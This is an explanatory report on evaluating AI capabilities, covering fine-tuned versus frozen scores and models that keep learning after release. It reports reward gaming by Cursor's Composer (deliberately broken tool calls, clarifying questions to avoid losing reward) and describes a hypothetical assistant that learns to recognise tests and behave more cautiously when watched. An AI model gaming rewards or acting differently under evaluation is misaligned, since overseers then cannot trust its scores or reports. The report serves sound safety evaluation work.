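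Whether an interval should include the variation between tasks depends on the claim. A statistical framework that CAISI published in 2026 separates accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider range of tasks that the benchmark represents. Claims about hazardous capability nearly always concern the wider range, so their intervals should include this variation. When the assessor compares a model before and after an update on the same tasks, however, much of the variation cancels out, because a hard task tends to be hard for both versions. The assessor should therefore calculate the gain on each task and give an interval for the gain itself.

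Choosing the best checkpoint by its test-set score biases that score upward, and an interval of this kind does not correct the bias. Suppose training produces ten checkpoints, each with a 50% chance of solving each of 40 tasks, and the assessor tests each checkpoint once. The best of the ten will score about 62% on average, by luck. If the assessor tested only one frozen version with the same 50% chance, the comparison would show an average gain of about 12 points with no real improvement. Real checkpoints' scores usually vary less by chance, because some tasks are always easy or always impossible. Wei and colleagues picked the best setting for each of their five methods using the same 36 challenges on which they reported the results, so their figure of more than 81% is probably a little high.

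The usual remedy is to divide the tasks. NAAIMES recommends an exploratory set of two to five items, a tuning set with 70–80% of the items and an evaluation set with the remaining 20–30%, though it notes that the absolute size of the sets matters more than the percentages. With a suite of 40 hacking tasks, this leaves about ten for the final score, which is far too few for most decisions. OpenAI avoided the problem by using separate collections of tasks. An assessor with only one collection could split it into four groups of ten, train four copies of the model on 30 tasks each, and score each copy on the ten it hadn't seen. Every task would then count towards the final score, but training would take four times as much compute.

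The pass@*k* formula can also fail, because it assumes that attempts are independent and interchangeable. Wei and colleagues point out that this isn't true of prompt refinement, where each attempt depends on the last failure, so they counted whether any of the first *k* attempts in the sequence succeeded. Attempts also depend on earlier ones when the weights are updated per task, and an assessor has to repeat the whole sequence several times to learn how much the result varies.

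### What to report

No single number can carry all this information, but a short list can.

| Figure | What it shows | Details to give with it |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen score, with refusals removed | What people can do without training | Prompts, tools and number of attempts |
| Best-of-N for the same compute as the training | Whether training beats repetition | N, and how the assessor recognised the best attempt |
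| Updated score at two or more budgets | Whether the score is still rising | Data, compute, working hours, recipes tried and number of runs |
| Same budget on a reference model | How much of the gain is particular to the new model | Why the assessor chose that model, and how many recipes it received |
| Feedback signal | Whether a real attacker could have had the same help | Who wrote the checks, and whether they also scored the test |

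For model A, the entry might give 40 frozen, 49 for best-of-N at $5,000, 50 after a $500 update and 55 after a $5,000 update, while model B rises from 45 to 48 after the same $5,000 update. Repeated attempts alone would then account for 9 of A's 15-point gain. Increasing spending on updates tenfold added 5 points, so A might reach 60 at around $50,000. B's modest gain suggests that the training data alone don't explain A's rise.

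The published protocols cover parts of this list. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) includes choosing an appropriate baseline, running a pilot study, keeping test data out of development, and recording both positive and negative results. AISI cites research finding that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. None of the techniques it lists changes the weights. Most of the checklist's principles can also be applied to fine-tuning, but they don't include a matched update on a reference model.

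Under guidance from METR (2024), assessors find the most important causes of failure on a development set and fix them, for example by training the model or improving its scaffolding. During the final test, they can correct spurious failures, such as a broken tool, but not real weaknesses, which they try in good faith to fix beforehand. This rule suits weight updates well, because an assessor who retrained the model after seeing the final failures would be training on the test.

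McCaslin and colleagues come closest to covering the updated score. They ask developers to describe the fine-tuning data, the limits on time or tokens, the number of runs and the results under alternative conditions, all in one document. A developer that followed the standard would have to show a frozen and an updated score side by side, or say that it hadn't tested both. Their checklist doesn't cover whether a comparison model had the same training, so a developer could meet it and still make the one-sided comparison that OpenAI made. Common practice falls short of even this standard. NIST's draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as only beginning to emerge.

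### Whether the frozen score should stay the headline

Even someone who accepts the whole list could want the frozen score reported first. Other people can rerun a frozen test on the same model, and the result doesn't depend on a private dataset or the fine-tuning team's skill. It can also be compared with frozen scores from earlier models. By contrast, updated scores may be poorly documented, because people who leave out their prompts are unlikely to describe a training run in full. *Frontier Lag* lists under-reported configurations as one of three causes of the elicitation gap in academic papers, along with outdated models and weaker versions from the same family.

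Frozen scores are less reproducible than this suggests, though. NAAIMES warns that answers can vary even when an assessor turns off random sampling, and that companies hosting the same model may compress it differently or allow different lengths of text. In tests of hazardous capability, the frozen score often comes from a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, which outsiders can't obtain. For an open model, an outsider with the recipe could at least repeat the update, although publishing the recipe might help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give such details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

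In a note on measuring ability when models can spend more to score higher, METR (2026) suggests that the raw score is enough if extra spending barely changes it, but that the metric has to account for the spending if it raises the score a lot. By this test, B's frozen score of 45 is fair to report as the main result because the update added only 3 points, while A's frozen score of 40 would mislead anyone deciding whether to publish the weights. An assessor can't tell which case applies without running at least one update.

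The frozen score is probably the better one to lead with for comparisons over time and for closed releases. For open weights, the verdict should be based on the updated score, with its budget stated in the same sentence. The developer should choose between them before seeing any results. Otherwise it could lead the report with A's frozen score of 40, on the grounds that anyone can reproduce it, and put the updated score of 55 in an appendix.

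## When the deployed system keeps learning: what one update before release can and cannot predict

A score measured after an update describes a model that someone trained once and then left alone, however carefully the assessor states the update's budget. A system that learns in use keeps changing, and its weights after a year depend on what users asked it and how they reacted to the answers, neither of which anyone knows before release. Whether one bounded update can approximate a year of these small changes depends partly on how they add up.

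### Updates that reset and updates that accumulate

After a per-task update, the model returns to its released weights, θ₀, so the order of the tasks doesn't matter and a bad update on one task can't affect the next. An assessor who runs the same procedure on held-out tasks before release closely imitates this kind of use.

When a system keeps its updates, the weights after *t* of them are:

θₜ = θ₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₜ

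Here Δᵢ is the change that update *i* makes. Each change depends on the earlier ones, because users react to answers that the earlier changes shaped. Changes too small to measure can also compound. If a model agrees to 1% of the requests it should refuse, and each daily update multiplies that share by 1.02, the share after one update is 1.02%, which no practical test could distinguish from 1%. After 180 days it is about 35%. Real drift might level off or reverse, but an assessor couldn't learn that from a single small update either.

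Evaluators can learn more about ability from a single large update. Fine-tuning a model for an afternoon on a few hundred worked exploits might improve its hacking about as much as a year of learning from conversations with users about security flaws. That gives a rough idea of how good the model could become at hacking, but not of whether or when ordinary use would make it that good.

### An assessment with a half-life

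Fazl Barez, one of Pacchiardi's co-authors, argued in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) that an assessment of a learning system goes out of date. If the weights change with use, a government institute's pre-release report no longer describes the model people are using.

Barez's example is an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot, whose weights change when users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. After passing its tests, CodeBot learns for six months and picks up exploitation techniques from security researchers doing legitimate work. Users who object to its refusals often turn out to have good reasons, so it gradually refuses less. It might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask and answer them more cautiously. None of this requires an attacker. Barez says the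 assessment has a half-life, but he doesn't estimate its length.

Fewer refusals wouldn't much alter the result of a capability threshold assessment, because assessors already test versions that don't refuse, but they would undermine any claim that the safeguards work. Assessors can estimate what CodeBot might learn from the security researchers by fine-tuning it in their domain. Learning to recognise tests is the hardest change to anticipate, because an ordinary fine-tuning run before release wouldn't reproduce it. It would also change how far assessors can trust later scores.

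A system that is tested continuously may learn from the tests how to pass them. Barez also points out that a harmful document can be deleted from a chatbot's memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

### Learning from users by late 2026

Barez wrote in January 2026 that learning of this kind hadn't reached frontier models at scale, and he thought it was still fairly far off. Lawfare reported early in the year that researchers had yet to make it robust enough for large language models. Even in July, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) wrote in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field largely treated continual learning as a problem of managing a model's context.

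The coding company Cursor was by then already retraining its model, Composer, on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version and turns their reactions into rewards, for instance by checking whether an edit stays in the code. It then adjusts all the weights, runs its own tests for significant regressions, and releases the new version if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the account to March 2026. Cursor had earlier used the method on Tab, its code-completion feature, with a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours according to *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026).

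The gains in Cursor's comparison of versions of Composer 1.5 were small. Edits persisted in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often. Composer also learned two ways to avoid losing reward. Cursor originally discarded sessions that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through monitoring and changed the reward. A fine-tuning run before release would probably have missed both behaviors, because they depended on how Cursor processed data from real users.

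Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count new versions released by a developer as continual learning. Each Composer version is a tested release, though Jackson and colleagues don't mention any tests for hazardous capabilities among the checks. An outside assessor would struggle to keep up, because Cursor could release 67 newer versions during a two-week assessment. But according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2 and 2.5 are based on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, which anyone can already download and train.

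Other companies sell the same kind of retraining as a service. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, a start-up, lets customers connect an open model to their own applications and retrain it automatically on feedback from real work. Its customers include the legal AI company Harvey and Nvidia. Each customer's model learns from different material, so there is no single updated version for an assessor to test.

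*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) proposes giving a model periods in which it stops taking input and consolidates what it has learned. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes the method, which Google publicised in October. The model moves what it picked up during use into long-term weights, putting new knowledge into previously unused parameters instead of overwriting old ones. It then trains on examples it generates for itself. In a test, the model learned to translate one new language after another and forgot almost nothing, while a model given standard fine-tuning lost the earlier languages. Google hasn't said that any of its products use the method.

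The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that, in a November preprint, an open model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly, without training, and raised its accuracy on held-out mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate, and the model ended five of the eight reported sessions by withdrawing its edit.

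The largest developers still seem to release fixed versions. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that month, each with its own identifier, and gives Claude Fable 5.2 a knowledge cutoff of June 2026. This is consistent with weights staying the same between releases, but doesn't prove that they do.

### Testing the course of learning

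Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that assessors let a copy of the system learn under controlled conditions and watch how it changes. In what they call a trajectory elicitation sandbox, the copy learns over many sessions, as it would in use. The assessor can script the sessions, have simulated users react to the system's answers, or let the system choose what to do next. At regular intervals the assessor switches off learning, runs the usual tests and switches learning back on. Switching off learning also addresses Barez's worry about continuous testing, since the copy can't learn from tests taken while learning is off.

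In a hypothetical example, a coding assistant scores 12% on a set of hacking tasks at release and 40% after one fine-tuning run on 400 worked examples of exploits. The assessor also lets four copies learn in a sandbox for six simulated months and tests them every two simulated months.

| Copy | Release | Month 2 | Month 4 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used for web design | 12% | 12% | 11% | 10% |
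| Used by a security team | 12% | 18% | 27% | 36% |
| Same security work, different order | 12% | 16% | 19% | 20% |
| Steered by an attacker | 12% | 25% | 39% | 52% |

The fine-tuned score of 40% was a reasonable upper bound for the three copies in ordinary use, but it didn't predict any of their scores well. The attacker's copy scored above 40% because it learned more from six months of chosen sessions than the tested model learned from 400 examples. A single update with a larger budget might have given an upper bound for the attacker's copy too.

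The two security copies did the same work in different orders and finished 16 points apart, which could be an effect of the order or of chance in training. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for software that plans a car's route through traffic, separates these explanations by repeating the training with a different random seed. It also compares every update with the version the sequence started from, counts the cases that got worse, and reports the worst stage. The worst stage also matters for hazardous capabilities, because a copy that reached 45% in month 3 would have been dangerous then, even if it fell back to 20% by month 6.

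Sandbox results can also be used to train a monitor that forecasts how a system will change. Given the system's current state and its next sessions, the monitor predicts later test results, such as whether an ability will cross a threshold. Pacchiardi and colleagues want it to report its uncertainty and to warn when a system becomes harder to predict or when someone seems to be steering it. The existing monitor they give as an example predicts how a model's behaviour shifts as evidence builds up within a conversation. Forecasting changes in weights over months would be much harder.

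### Small differences and several end states

Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two obstacles that could defeat this approach. One is sensitivity to small differences. Weather forecasters understand the physics well, but their long-range forecasts fail because tiny errors in measuring today's weather grow exponentially. If a learning system behaves in the same way, a gap *d*₀ between a sandbox copy and a deployed copy grows as:

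*d*(*t*) = *d*₀ · exp(λ*t*)

Here λ is the rate of growth, and the gap grows from *d*₀ to D in time ln(D/*d*₀)/λ. If the gap doubles every week and the copies start 0.1 points apart on some test, they would be 10 points apart after about 6.6 weeks. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely would add only 3.3 weeks to the useful forecast.

The other obstacle is that a learning system may settle into any of several stable patterns of behaviour, depending on its early experience. Watching it settle into one may reveal nothing about the others, and feedback from users could make a pattern harder to leave. Suppose 1% of ordinary histories lead to a pattern in which the assistant readily helps with attacks. A hundred randomly chosen sandbox runs would miss it about 37% of the time, yet among a million private copies, about 10,000 would end up there. An attacker would do more damage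 than random histories would, because he would search for the ones that lead to this pattern.

Nobody has yet shown how common either problem is in systems that learn through their weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that both are plausible, and that two copies drifting apart would be enough to demonstrate sensitivity, but no number of well-behaved copies could rule it out.

They suggest that developers design systems to avoid the problem, for example with update rules that make slightly different copies grow more alike over time. Developers could also limit how much experience a system accumulates, or pause and undo learning when forecasts start to fail. But a system that seeks out novelty may be harder to forecast, while one that avoids surprises may get stuck in a bad pattern. Developers would also have to adopt these designs voluntarily.

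### Whether fine-tuning before release already does the job

Assessors already fine-tune models, attack them and elicit their best performance to map what the models could become. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that they share this aim, but argue that current practice ignores information about how people will use the system. That information would allow a more refined forecast of both harmless and harmful change, they say.

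The reply is convincing if the question is whether anyone could turn the model into a capable hacker. Details about ordinary users add little there, and an assessor would learn more from a good fine-tuning run with a generous budget. But the developer can't learn from a single run how many customers' copies will become capable hackers without anyone intending it, or how soon.

Most of their evidence that weight changes go wrong also comes from deliberate training. They cite a case in which OpenAI rewarded a "Nerdy" personality and the model began to mention goblins more often, and another in which training a model on narrow bad behaviour made it misbehave much more widely. Both cases suggest that one-off training can reveal worrying side effects if the assessor tests for more than the trained skill, but they don't show that months of small updates would produce the same effects.

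### Margins, retests, drift limits and logs

An assessor can also allow for later change without updating the weights, for example by setting a safety margin below the threshold to cover whatever the model gains between tests. If ability rises by at most *v* points a month and the developer retests every *T* months, the margin must be at least *v* · *T*. At 2 points a month and six months between tests, that is 12 points. A margin can cover learning in use, better tools and fine-tuning of stolen weights, as long as *v* is a fair guess. However, legitimate users lose some access to models that would never have crossed the threshold. A trial update before release helps the developer set the margin.

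Anthropic's earlier policies show how hard it is to choose a testing interval. Anthropic (2023) committed to test for the next level of dangerous capability after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The October 2024 version kept the fourfold trigger but replaced three months with six months' worth of improvements made after pre-training. Anthropic explained, in a passage quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, that the shorter interval had forced teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. The critic who quotes this explanation considered the new wording weaker and wanted a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

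Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reorganised the policy around a safety roadmap and Risk Reports, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps both. According to *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports*, the reports appear every three to six months and cover capabilities, threats and safeguards, and outside experts review some of them. The person who led the rewrite says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the extra transparency but notes that it still depends largely on the company's own reporting. A report every few months suits a model that changes with each release, but if a model changes every five hours, the developer would also need a trigger based on how much the model has learned since the last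 test.

Retesting covers anything a system has learned by the time of the test, whether it is in the weights or in memory. It becomes impractical when every customer has a private copy. It can also miss gradual gains if each version is compared only with the previous one. If a developer accepts any update that raises the hacking score by less than 2 points, 50 updates of half a point each will pass and together raise the score by 25 points. Comparing each version with the one that assessors originally tested would catch this.

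Testing every update can also block useful learning. If a developer runs ten independent checks on each update, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and rejects any update that fails a check, it will reject about 40% of harmless updates. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026) warns that a check that rejects every update lets no harmful ones through but also stops the system from improving. It recommends recording the useful updates that a check rejects and the cost of testing.

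Barez proposes limits on drift, under which a deployed model must stay within a measurable distance of the version that assessors tested, and a larger change triggers a new assessment. This suits gradual learning through weights, and a developer could check it automatically. But it is hard to choose what to measure. The Rio Times describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%, so a limit on how far the weights move could miss a large change in ability. Measuring answers to a fixed set of questions would be better, but only for abilities that the questions cover. A tight limit would also stop the model from learning things that customers want.

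Barez hopes that developers will eventually look inside a model to check whether the mechanisms behind its refusals survive each update. The tools for this don't exist yet, and checking that refusals are intact wouldn't show whether the model had become better at hacking.

Update logs record what a system learned and when. They cover any learning on the developer's servers, and with saved copies of earlier weights they let the developer find the update that caused a problem and return to a version before it. They cost less than repeated testing, but they require keeping records of customers' sessions, which may be confidential. Logs don't prevent harm, and they are useful only after the developer notices a problem. Retests, drift limits and logs all stop working for downloaded or stolen copies, for which the developer has only the margin it set before release and whatever its own trial updates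 revealed.
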